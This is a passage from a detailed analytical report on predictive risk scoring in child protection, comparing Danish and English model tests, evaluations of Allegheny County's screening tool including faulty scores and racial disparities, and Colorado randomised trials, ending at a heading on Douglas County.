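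In *We need to talk about machine learning*, Sanders estimated that about ten councils were already using tools of this kind, and he called on anyone who claimed the tools worked to publish how well they performed. Hackney, in London, had abandoned one in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". In a poll of 129 social workers for the report, 34% opposed any use of such predictions, and only 26% supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help.

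### Why the results differ

The English team preferred average precision to the AUC because the AUC can look impressive when an outcome is rare. To calculate average precision, one works down the ranking from the highest score, notes the precision each time a child with the outcome appears, and averages those figures. If one child in 100 has the outcome and a model ranks that child fifth, the child is ahead of 95 of the other 99, so the AUC is 0.96. But an agency would have to look at five children to find that child, so the average precision is only 0.20.

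The Danish team reported almost the same measure, which it called area under the precision-recall curve. Its best model scored 0.23, or 0.21 with the limited data. This is about seven times the 0.03 expected from guessing, but it is far below 0.65, so the model would have failed the English test.

Average precision depends on how common the outcome is, and Rosholm and colleagues warn against comparing it across datasets. But most of the English outcomes were about as rare as removal in Denmark, so differences in rarity are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The English threshold was demanding for a tool that only prompts a person to look again, although What Works considered it too low for a model in use.

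The two sets of error rates also reflect different cut-offs. The Danish rates come from flagging one referral in five, while the English averages, for an outcome that occurs in 5% of cases, are equivalent to flagging one case in 40. The difference between catching three-quarters of removals in Denmark and missing four-fifths of at-risk children in England therefore does not, on its own, show that the Danish model ranks children better.

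The Danish model probably does rank cases better than the English models, only ten of which, out of 24, had an AUC above 0.65. One reason is that its task was easier. It predicted what caseworkers would do in the four months after a referral arrived, when trivial and grave reports were still mixed together. Several English models predicted which cases would deteriorate over the next year or more, after social workers had already closed or assessed them and had usually dealt with the most obvious ones. The closest Danish equivalent is the test on late interventions, where only 31% fell in the top fifth, although the Danish team had not trained its model for that purpose.

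The Danish model was also trained on far more data than the English models. Its 120,395 referrals included more than 4,000 that led to removal. The English team had three to seven years of records from the four authorities. An authority with 5,000 usable cases and an outcome in 3% of them would provide only 150 examples of that outcome. More cases might have improved just over half of the English models, but adding older records was unlikely to help. Combining records from several authorities would add recent cases, provided that the authorities recorded them in similar ways.

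The model did nearly as well without most of Denmark's linked national registers, so they may have mattered less than one would expect. They probably helped mainly by supplying similar and nearly complete records for the whole country.

The Danish test was also easier than some of the English ones. The researchers split the referrals at random, so the model was tested on referrals from the same 21 months it learned from. A model in use has to predict cases from a later period, when staff, rules and the kinds of referral may have changed. Some of the English versions were tested on later cases, and the Danish AUC might also fall in such a test.

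### The Danish trial that never took place

Neither test could show what a caseworker would do with a score. Danish researchers had planned to study this. *Developing a statistical model for assessment of referrals of children at risk* (2022) describes a pilot in which 13 social workers in two municipalities assessed 208 referrals and rated the risk before and after seeing the model's score. A member of SCRA's staff proposed a similar procedure in Scotland.

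Workers in the pilot saw the score only after they had finished their normal casework, so it could not affect any family, according to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023). The centre, a child-research institute at Aarhus University, ran the project with VIA University College. They had planned a second pilot and then a randomised trial, but dropped both in June 2022 (TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, *Baggrund for juridiske analyser*, 2022).

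The team decided not to go ahead with the trial, mainly for legal reasons. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022) explains that independent legal experts doubted whether the tool could lawfully be used on real cases. It would draw on the same fixed list of facts about every family, without anyone judging whether a particular case called for them. A minor referral might therefore lead a municipality to examine a family more closely than it could justify. The law firm Poul Schmith disagreed and saw no need to change the tool, but could not rule out that a more detailed objection would succeed. The trial would also have had to take place before a new Children's Act, which was expected in April 2023.

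The legal objection also applies to most other predictive risk models, because they need the same inputs for every family, whereas a caseworker can stop looking into a family once a report turns out to be trivial.

By August 2023, the researchers were planning workshops where social workers would try the tool on fictional cases. This version predicted removal within twelve months and ranked each child against others of the same age. The researchers advised against tying fixed decisions to particular scores, since a social worker will always have information that the tool lacks. Aalborg University lists a 2025 paper by Nirmalarajan on lessons from such a "sandbox" experiment. No Danish trial on live cases appears to have followed.

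Some English researchers have used similar data for other purposes. In *‘Big data’ and social work*, Coulthard analysed decisions about 67,000 children in care proceedings between 2015 and 2017, and about 5,000 social workers' statements, to investigate why applications to the family courts had risen so steeply. In Oxfordshire, researchers studied which referrals were most likely to escalate and found that the strongest predictors were poverty, special educational needs and parents' mental health. The county council used the results to decide where to put new family hubs, according to the University of Oxford's *Mapping where children's social care falls short*. An error in that analysis could put a hub in the wrong neighbourhood, but it would not cause a family to be investigated.

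## Allegheny County: workers and a risk score since 2016

The Danish and English tests did not use their scores in decisions about real families. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has shown a risk score to its hotline staff since August 2016. The county introduced the score across the whole hotline without a randomised trial, so researchers have had to compare workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of always following the score, or compare one period with another.

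### How the tool works

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse but lets it screen out other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool applies only to these discretionary referrals, which made up 79% of all referrals in 2017, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019). Research on the tool therefore provides little evidence of how well a score would sort allegations of beatings or sexual abuse.

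*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how the county screens calls. The worker who takes the call gathers information, makes a recommendation and only then runs the tool. A supervisor sees the score and makes the final decision.

Version 1 used county records about the children and adults named in the referral, including earlier child-welfare involvement, criminal history, public mental-health and addiction services, and public assistance. One of its two models estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the referral out. The other estimated the chance of foster placement within two years if the county screened it in. The tool converted each estimate to a number from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of cases.

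Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the referral. If one child had a 1 for a new referral and a 15 for placement, and a sibling had a 10 and a 3, the screen showed 15. Taking the maximum pushes scores up. A single model would put about 30% of children between 15 and 20, which the tool labelled high risk. In the data that Cheng and her co-authors used, about 62% of children belonged to referrals in that range.

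If any child in a referral had a placement score of 18 or more, the tool displayed a "mandatory" screen-in, which a supervisor could override after recording the reasons. About 29% of children in discretionary referrals met this threshold between August 2016 and May 2018, and supervisors screened out 21% of them.

Version 2 replaced the first version in late 2018. The county dropped the model that predicted new referrals and the data on public assistance, and added birth records. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) compares several methods for the new version, including LASSO, a type of regression which drops variables that add little to the prediction.

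The rules for staff also changed. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), by 2023 a supervisor had to approve any screen-out if the score was 17 or more and a child was aged 16 or under. If the score was below 11 and no child was under 12, the recommendation was to screen out. Child Welfare Monitor reports that a screener could override that recommendation without a supervisor, while Cheng and colleagues say that only a supervisor could. The investigators who later visit the family do not see the score.

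According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool predicts safety problems so serious that a judge would order the child's removal within two years. The county's website still had a page about the tool in September 2026, but that does not establish which version or rules staff were using by then.

### When the displayed score was wrong

During the tool's first 17 months, a fault made it display some wrong scores. Its database queries sometimes returned zero for events that were in the records, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 discretionary referrals, found that most of the errors were small, and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and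 corrected scores.

Workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in (sent for investigation) almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the rest. They also overrode some scores that were too high, screening in 66% of all cases that the tool displayed as mandatory, but 57% of those that it displayed as mandatory by mistake.

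Workers could do this because they still had access to the county's database, which held the correct records. A worker who saw three earlier referrals in the file could tell that a score of 4 was suspect. In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the corrected score, whatever later happened to the child. The study therefore shows that people can catch faulty data when they can read the file themselves, but not that they can recognise when a correctly calculated score is too high or too low for a family. Every predictive risk model makes that second kind of error.

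The workers may also have been paying little attention to the score. A worker who never looked at it, and judged each family from the records and the call, would produce much the same pattern. Among children who should have had the mandatory flag, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score the tool showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

This is hard to reconcile with another result. Before the tool was introduced, workers screened in 58% of the children whose corrected scores would have triggered the flag. Afterwards they screened in 71%, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors attribute the rise to the tool. If the flag caused the rise, workers should have screened in fewer of the children who should have been flagged but were not. Badly wrong scores were rare, so this shortfall may be too small to see in the data. Alternatively, another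 change may have caused the rise. De-Arteaga and her co-authors knew of no other policy change at the time, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several that accompanied the tool's full introduction.

The results of the investigations give some support to the workers' decisions. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. But investigators read much of the same history as the screeners, so their agreement is not an independent check. Chouldechova also helped build the tool's models.

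The county surveyed its own staff at about the same time, in January 2018. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) reports that 72% of call screeners thought scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11% thought they did a moderate amount of the time. Only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. Some screeners may have noticed the effects of the fault without knowing that it existed.

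### Workers compared with the score alone

Cheng and her co-authors used corrected scores to compare workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy in which the tool alone decided. The policy would screen in every referral with a score of 15 or more and screen out the rest.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
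| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone, same referrals as workers with the tool | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 |

The gap was smaller with the workers' decisions than with the score at every cut-off of 10 or higher that the researchers tried, although the difference was among the largest at a cut-off of 15.

The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children narrowed mostly because workers investigated fewer Black children. Workers screened out 22.3% of all Black children despite high scores and screened in 13.1% despite lower scores. They screened out 17.6% of white children despite high scores. The paper says they screened in 29.5% of white children despite lower scores, but its published counts imply about 19.5%. Workers therefore investigated about nine fewer Black children and two more white children per 100 in each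 group than if they had followed the score alone. Whether that was fairer depends on how many of those nine Black children were in danger, which can't be determined from the screen-in rates.

Overall, the workers' decisions matched the hypothetical policy for about 64% of children, a kappa of roughly 0.25. The remaining 36% or so is not an override rate, because scores from 10 to 14 came with no recommendation.

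The 20-point gap may also exaggerate what workers had to correct, because it comes from the recalculated scores. In county figures that Cheng and colleagues quote, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children scored in the high range up to the end of 2017, a gap of eight points. The fault could explain part of the difference between the two gaps, as could a separate count for mandatory screen-ins. If workers saw scores with an eight-point gap, their own nine-point gap is much less of an achievement.

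In July 2021, the researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors to find out how they used the tool. One screener was assessing a family with a score of 11, which she thought low. A friend had reported the mother for using drugs and neglecting her four children, some of whom had bad teeth, and a month earlier someone had reported one of the children for truancy. The screener recommended an investigation because of the combination of problems, and said one or two of them would not have been enough. Another screener wanted to screen out a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody.

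Nine of the 13 said that the tool gave families too high a score if they had used many public services and too low a score if they had not. Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, has made a similar criticism. County data include a poorer family's visits to a public clinic but not the visits of a family that pays for a private therapist. The county replied that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits would get. That answers the claim that benefits always raise a family's score, but not the wider objection, because mental-health and criminal records can also reflect poverty. One supervisor made this point to the researchers in 2021, when the model no longer used data on public assistance.

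The interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and under Version 2, so they can only suggest how workers might have narrowed the gap. Some workers said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they ignored race entirely, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome."

By Cheng and her co-authors' measure, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. A screen-in counted as correct if the child went into foster care within two years or had a new referral within two months, and a screen-out counted as correct if neither happened.

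Both percentages look poor, but screening out everyone would probably have scored far higher, so the difference between the two is more informative. On these outcomes, the score alone would have done substantially better than the workers. For every 1,000 children, it would have screened in about 42 more and made 45 more correct decisions. It would therefore have picked up about 44 more of the children who had one of the outcomes, with almost no change in the number of other children investigated.

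However, the workers' decisions affected the outcomes. A screen-in that prevented harm can count as an error. If a worker screened out a child with a high score and someone called again the next month, the score counts as correct. But placement normally follows an investigation, which made the workers' screen-ins more likely to prove correct. The net effect is unknown. The comparison is also between workers who saw some faulty scores and a corrected score they never saw.

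Before workers had the tool, they were right for 49.7% of children, and the score alone would have been right for 55.2%. Workers' accuracy fell after they began using the tool, but so did the score's, which suggests that the later referrals were harder to judge. The score's lead over the workers shrank from 5.5 points to 4.5, which is at most weak evidence that the score improved their decisions.

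Workers objected more basically that they were looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a child left alone with a drunk parent, rather than trying to predict these events. Several said that a new referral may only mean a feud between divorced parents who keep reporting each other. The designers had also noted problems with using new referrals as an outcome before they removed it in 2018. Two screeners criticized the use of placement, saying that children often go into foster care without any concern about abuse or neglect, for instance after a teenager refuses to go home. One pointed out that the agency raises the risk of removal simply by getting involved, because nobody else can remove a child.

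The best evidence that the score tracks something beyond the agency's own decisions comes from hospital data. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Vaithianathan, one of the tool's designers, and others, which found that children with higher Version 2 scores were treated in hospital for injuries at higher rates. That work does not compare the score with workers. The county and the ethical analysis it commissioned have also argued that it might be unethical not to use such an accurate tool, but the comparison with workers rests on the disputed outcomes.

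### What counted as accurate in 2019

The county hired Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford University to evaluate Version 1. They compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool, with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the four months in between, when the tool gave no score if it did not find the children in county records, even if it found their parents.

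A decision to screen a child in counted as accurate if the investigation led to further action, meaning that the agency opened a case, reopened an old one or linked the referral to an open case. It also counted as accurate if the investigation led to no action but someone reported the child again within two months. A decision to screen a child out counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

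After adjustment for the mix of children, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.6% for screen-ins and fell from 84.7% to 83.5% for screen-outs. The decrease for screen-outs was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073).

A screen-in counts as accurate if the investigator opens a case, so the agency's own decisions can make its screening look accurate. For example, a screener might send a family for investigation because of its long history of referrals, and the investigator might open a case because of the same history. The screen-in would then count as accurate, although nobody had established that the child was in danger. If investigators opened a case on every family they visited, every screen-in would count as accurate. Keeping the score from investigators removes the most direct way for screening to influence their decisions, but they still know that a colleague thought the family should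 be investigated.

Links to open cases make the problem worse, because an earlier decision about the family then counts as evidence that the new one was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues report new acceptances and links to existing cases separately, for a slightly different set of referrals. Among investigated families, the share newly accepted rose from 18% to 21%, and the share linked to existing cases rose from 19% to 23%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from families the agency was already working with.

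If a second call came within two months, the evaluators counted a screen-in as right and a screen-out as wrong, so repeated calls from a spiteful neighbour would always support the decision to investigate. They reasoned that a second call may reveal a continuing problem that the screener had sensed. That is sometimes true, but in the screen-ins counted as right for this reason, an investigator had just visited and found no reason to act.

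Both measures can also shift easily when the agency changes how many families it investigates. If screeners screen out their weakest cases, a larger share of the remaining investigations will lead to action, and a few more of the screened-out children will be reported again. The evaluation found this pattern, and the screen-in rate fell. The table shows the changes together per 1,000 children, calculated from the adjusted estimates.

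| Decision and what followed | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, "accurate" | 213 | 213 |
| Screened in, not "accurate" | 275 | 244 |
| Screened out, no new referral within two months | 434 | 453 |
| Screened out, new referral within two months | 78 | 90 |

On these figures, the county investigated about 31 fewer children per 1,000, which spared some families an unnecessary visit. The number of accurate screen-ins, where the child did need action, stayed the same, but about 12 more of the children screened out were soon reported again. The unadjusted figures are somewhat better, with accurate screen-ins rising from 207 to 215. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that 24 more children a month were screened in accurately, but they apply the higher accuracy to a fixed number of screen-ins.

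The county also changed other policies when it introduced the tool. Previously, staff had to arrange a preliminary home visit, called a field screen, for many families with a child under seven. The county lowered the age to four and added other conditions. Call screeners, who had mainly collected information for supervisors, began making formal recommendations. The evaluators therefore attribute their results to the tool "and associated policies". They think the change in field screening may explain why accuracy for screen-outs fell most among children aged four to six.

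The researchers also found that accuracy for screen-ins rose by about ten points when the tool came fully into use, then declined by about half a point a month, faster than before the tool. The screen-in rate had been falling before the tool but then levelled off, so without the tool it might have fallen further.

The evaluation did not find that screeners became more alike in accuracy when they were all given the same score for the same family. Among the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period, the standard deviation of accuracy for screen-ins went from 2.2 points to 3.1. The change was not significant, and the evaluation's text describes it as a decrease, although its table shows an increase.

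More worryingly, the 11 screeners diverged from the rest of the staff after the tool was introduced. Before it, each group screened in about 48% of children. Afterwards, the 11 screened in 53% and the others 36%. These figures make it hard to claim that the tool made screeners more consistent, but they do not prove that it made them less so, because they are not adjusted for the kinds of referral each group received and the second group's membership changed over time.

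Cheng and her co-authors say they prepared the same data to match the evaluation, but they report screen-in rates of 62% for Black children and 53% for white children after the tool was introduced, much higher than the evaluation's 50% and 43%. The two studies therefore differ on whether investigations became more or less common. Cheng and her co-authors counted every referral not marked as screened out, excluded families with active cases and included the first four months. These choices may explain some of the difference, though the two studies' rates from before the tool was introduced are close.

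### A second evaluation with a different yardstick

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) evaluated the tool again after the county had changed it. They compared the same period before the tool's introduction with October 2019 to March 2021. They also looked at abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. If an outcome changed as much for these reports as for the others, the tool was probably not the cause.

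Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* reports results that differ from those of 2019. The chance of a screen-in rose by two percentage points instead of falling by three. Children with low scores became less likely to be investigated and children with high scores much more likely, so by then the score, or the rules attached to it, was clearly influencing decisions.

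The chance that an investigated child had a case opened fell by eight percentage points, or 20%. Under the 2019 definition, this would have been a large loss of accuracy. The county attributes the fall to other policies, because case openings after abuse reports also fell, by 18.4%. This explanation is sensible, but it undermines the 2019 result. If other policies can lower the measure by 20%, it could also have risen by three points for reasons unrelated to better screening. The first evaluation did not compare the rise with abuse reports, which could have ruled this out.

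New referrals within six months became less common among the discretionary cases, but more common after abuse reports. The first evaluation, in 2019, had found a slight rise in new referrals within two months of a screen-out. The two evaluations used different versions of the tool, different periods and different follow-up times. The second also grouped calls made within 14 days into one episode, so it did not count a quick second call as a new referral. This grouping is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the first evaluation had found that fewer than 3% of referrals were followed by another within a week. The fall among discretionary cases did not extend to the children with the highest scores, whom the tool is meant to bring to the agency's attention.

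Removals within six months of an investigation also fell, significantly for discretionary referrals and hardly at all for abuse reports. The county attributes this to better screening. But the tool predicts removal, so if it leads the county to investigate more of the children who are likely to be removed, removals among investigated children should rise, at least at first. A fall could mean that help arrived in time, or that investigators had become more reluctant to remove children. The evaluation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because better screening could either raise or lower removals.

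The later period also included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. When schools closed, teachers saw less of their pupils and could report fewer of them. The comparison with abuse reports only partly accounts for this, because teachers may play a larger role in noticing truancy and neglect than in noticing serious injuries. The evaluators adjusted for the date and for truancy allegations but acknowledged that the pandemic made the second evaluation much harder than the first.

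### Racial gaps before and after the tool

When the first evaluation came out, Allegheny County announced in *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019) that the tool and its accompanying policies had improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities. However, the evaluation found that adjusted accuracy for screen-ins rose by 6.5 points for white children and did not change for Black children.

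The two descriptions rest largely on the same numbers. Before the tool was introduced, 47.3% of investigated Black children and 39.3% of investigated white children had further action or a new referral. Afterwards, the figures were 47.5% and 46.4%. As rates of intervention, these figures show the gap shrinking from eight points to about one. The evaluation treated them as rates of accuracy, by which only white children's referrals benefited. In the adjusted figures, accuracy was four points lower for Black children than for white children by the end.

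*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) uses a difference-in-differences design. For example, if the screen-in rate fell from 53% to 50% for Black children and rose from 43% to 44% for white children, the gap would narrow by four percentage points, from 10 to 6. A triple-difference design then subtracts the change in the same gap among cases that the tool did not affect. If that gap narrowed by one point, the estimated effect of the tool would be a three-point reduction.

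Rittenhouse and her co-authors concluded that the tool reduced disparities in screening, case openings and removals. According to the county's summary, it reduced the gap in investigations by 46%, in case openings by 91% and in removals within three months by 73%, all statistically significant. The study's design accounts for changes that affect Black and white families equally, but not for another policy that affected them differently at the same time, as the new rules on field screening might have.

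The available estimates for screening all point the same way, but they measure different gaps.

| Study | Later period | Kind of gap | Change in the screen-in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016 to May 2018 | All discretionary referrals | 11.3 to 9 points |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019 | December 2016 to May 2018 | All discretionary referrals | 9.4 to 7.4 points |
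| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019 | December 2016 to May 2018 | Similar children, including similar scores | 1.3 to −0.8 points, neither distinguishable from zero |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023 | October 2019 to March 2021 | Similar children, including similar scores | 32% smaller, not significant |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | After adoption | Difference-in-differences | 46% smaller, significant |

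In its summary, the county reports "striking alignment" between the second evaluation, the work of Rittenhouse and colleagues and a randomised trial in Colorado. But in the second evaluation, the gap narrowed significantly only in case openings, where 92% of it disappeared, compared with 15% for abuse reports. The changes for investigations and removals were not significant. The county also describes the work of Rittenhouse and colleagues as independent, although two of her co-authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also co-wrote the report on the tool's development, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018).

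De-Arteaga and colleagues looked only at the period up to December 2017. They found that screen-ins fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities.

Showing workers a score with a 20-point gap between Black and white children could still narrow the gap in their own decisions. One explanation is that the gap between all Black and white children differs from the gap between children with the same score. Suppose 70 of 100 Black children and 50 of 100 white children have high scores. If workers begin to screen in every child with a high score and nobody else, they will treat children with the same score alike but investigate 20 more Black children than white. The tool could therefore make treatment more even among children with equal scores while widening the overall gap.

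In practice the overall gap narrowed slightly, so workers cannot simply have followed the score. Cheng and her co-authors think workers' discretion was essential to any reduction, but they cannot say whether the tool prompted the reduction, for instance by making workers reflect on their own biases, or whether the gap would have narrowed without the tool.

Treating families with the same score alike is also unfair if the scores are biased. If neighbours, police and clinics generate more records about Black families than about white families whose children are in the same danger, a Black child with a score of 16 is safer, on average, than a white child with the same score. Treating them alike would mean investigating too many Black families or too few white ones, and an evaluation that adjusts for the score would show no disparity.

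## Colorado's randomised trials of workers with and without a score

Researchers in Allegheny County could only compare hotline decisions before and after the county introduced its risk score, and other policies changed at about the same time. Two trials in Colorado avoided this problem by randomising which referrals workers discussed with a score. Grimon and Mills ran one in a large, unnamed county, and Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the other in Douglas County.

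### A score for some families and not for others

Grimon and Mills's trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers held their usual morning meetings. Someone read the new report aloud, and a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. For families in the intervention group, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest score most prominent. For the control group it showed nothing, and the note-taker wrote "No Score". The team then talked until everyone agreed whether to screen the referral in.

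The trial randomised whole households rather than single referrals, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. This matters because the children averaged 2.2 referrals each during the trial. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

The developers had trained the model on about 500,000 records from across the state. Its AUC was 0.76 for foster placement within two years. The highest score, 20, meant a 48% chance of placement in that time. Most of the model's predictive power came from the family's history with the agency. The model did not use the current allegation, because the text of new reports never reached the servers that calculated the scores. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if the caller had clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

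Teams were free to ignore the tool. They recorded a score in their notes in 73% of the cases where one was available, but actual use was probably higher, since some teams may have looked at the score without writing it down.

### Hospital visits as a measure of harm

Grimon and Mills judged the teams' decisions by the children's later hospital visits anywhere in Colorado, a proxy outcome that does not depend on the agency's decisions. They excluded visits in the first 30 days after the referral, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem.

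The researchers built a harm index from counts of six kinds of visit. For each kind, they took the child's number of visits, subtracted the control group's average and divided by the control group's standard deviation. They then averaged the six results and rescaled that average in the same way. An index of 0 is the control group's average, and 1 is one standard deviation worse. Because all six kinds count equally, a rare event such as a doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment raises the index far more than one urgent visit does.

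With the score available, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The table gives the estimates for its six parts.

| Kind of visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | −69 (−13%) | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 (−21%) | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 (−12%) | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | −34 (−44%) | 0.06 |
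| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (−34%) | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 12 | −2 (−16%) | 0.59 |

The trial's best-known result is a 21% fall in injury admissions. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. All six estimates are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent because the outcomes overlap. For example, one urgent visit for an overdose taken in self-harm could count under three of them.

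Grimon and Mills registered the kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. Several other ways of combining them give similar results. The weakest result, a 13% fall with p = 0.100, comes from counting each relevant visit once, which is perhaps the most natural method.

The effect also seems to depend on a small number of children with very frequent or serious visits. About 1.5% of children in the control group were in the worst 1% of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with about 0.6% of those whose teams had the score. This is a 60% reduction, or roughly 20 fewer children than expected. Children in the worst 1% were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged about six, having 20 fewer of them would account for the entire fall in the index. When the researchers counted only whether a child had each kind of visit, and not how many,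 the fall was smaller and not significant.

Ideally, better screening would reduce the most extreme cases, and this group included more than half of the children with diagnosed maltreatment. But Grimon and Mills had not preregistered this test, and much of the difference of 20 children could be due to chance. Their estimate that the tool more than paid for itself relies on the same 20 children.

Mistakes in running the trial add some doubt. The developers' software overwrote some families' assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. A later correction moved 80 children from the control group into the group with the score. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that none of those 80 had any relevant hospital visits, the fall in the index would be 0.041 (p = 0.101).

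The trial found no clear effect on new referrals or removals, the outcomes that Allegheny's evaluators relied on. About 61% of children in the control group had a new referral. The rate was 1.8 percentage points lower with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For removals, the trial was too small to detect even a 15% change reliably. New referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools rose by 7.6%, but neither change was significant. Using only the agency's own records, one would conclude that the score had made no difference.

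### Where the investigations went

Teams screened in about 30% of children whether or not they had the score. So if the score helped, it did so by changing which families they investigated. The screen-in rate was almost the same at every score, with and without the tool, so any such change did not come from investigating more children with high scores.

Grimon and Mills also examined whether teams with the score made better choices about which children to screen out. Because families were randomly assigned, less later harm among screened-out children would mean that teams with the score left fewer endangered children without a visit. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

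Investigators' findings support this result. They recorded an injury in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used the score, compared with 6% in the control group. Investigators did not have access to the tool, so the difference probably reflects which families they were sent to.

The results were similar for hospital visits before the referral, although teams could not see medical records. Among children with scores of 16 or more, teams that were not shown the score tended to investigate those with fewer hospital visits, while teams that were shown it did not.

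Surprisingly, these results imply that the average investigation prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm when the team had the score. About 70% of children were screened out. If they were in less danger than screened-out children in the control group by 0.06 standard deviations, the investigated 30% must have been in more danger than their counterparts by about 0.14 (0.06 × 0.7 / 0.3). Yet harm across all the children fell by 0.05, so the investigated children must also have ended up slightly better off than those in the control group, by about 0.03.

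That is a large benefit to expect from choosing families better. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial were only 0.46 standard deviations above the others on the index. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams picked families whom a visit could help, not just those at highest risk. For example, another investigation may achieve little for a child with a score of 20 who was investigated a few months earlier. Chance may also have made the benefit look larger than it was, since all these estimates are imprecise.

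The teams' notes give some clues to how their discussions changed. Grimon and Mills trained a language model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics could predict which teams had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. They also searched the notes for words they had chosen themselves. Notes from teams with a score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate" (p = 0.039).

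The researchers take the notes as a sign that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them consider whether something had recently changed. The notes are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a team that has just seen a number based on past referrals might write "prior" more often without thinking any differently about the child.

Most of the reduction in harm came in difficult cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes or a discussion of at least 15 minutes. This also fits the idea that the score freed up workers' attention, though there was also more harm to prevent in these cases.

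The estimates have changed as the study developed. The abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) reported that injury admissions fell by 32% and that teams with the tool investigated more low-scoring children and fewer high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills now attribute the odd pattern of investigations to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool, and have removed them from the analysis. The correction is reasonable, but it shows that the results can depend heavily on which children are included.

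### Racial and other gaps

The county is 92% white, and only 170 children in the trial, or 3.6%, were recorded as Black. When teams weren't shown the score, they screened in Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. The gap was largest among children with below-median scores, and in that group it mostly disappeared when teams saw the score.

Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so a different decision about one child would have changed the rate by more than four points. When Grimon and Mills ran the test as registered, using the full 1-to-20 score instead of splitting it at the median, the change was not significant. The result is not strong evidence that the tool reduces racial bias, but it is a good reason to repeat the trial in a county with more Black families.

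Gaps in later harm also appeared to shrink, with the estimated gaps on the harm index falling by 55% to 82% for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food benefits. None of these changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.10 to 0.55). An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills later found that a statistical command had produced it in error.

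The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which uses data to update a stated range of possibilities. They began by treating any change from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase as equally likely. After updating, they could rule out a worsening in most cases for ethnicity, gender and income, but they advise more caution about race.

### Douglas County

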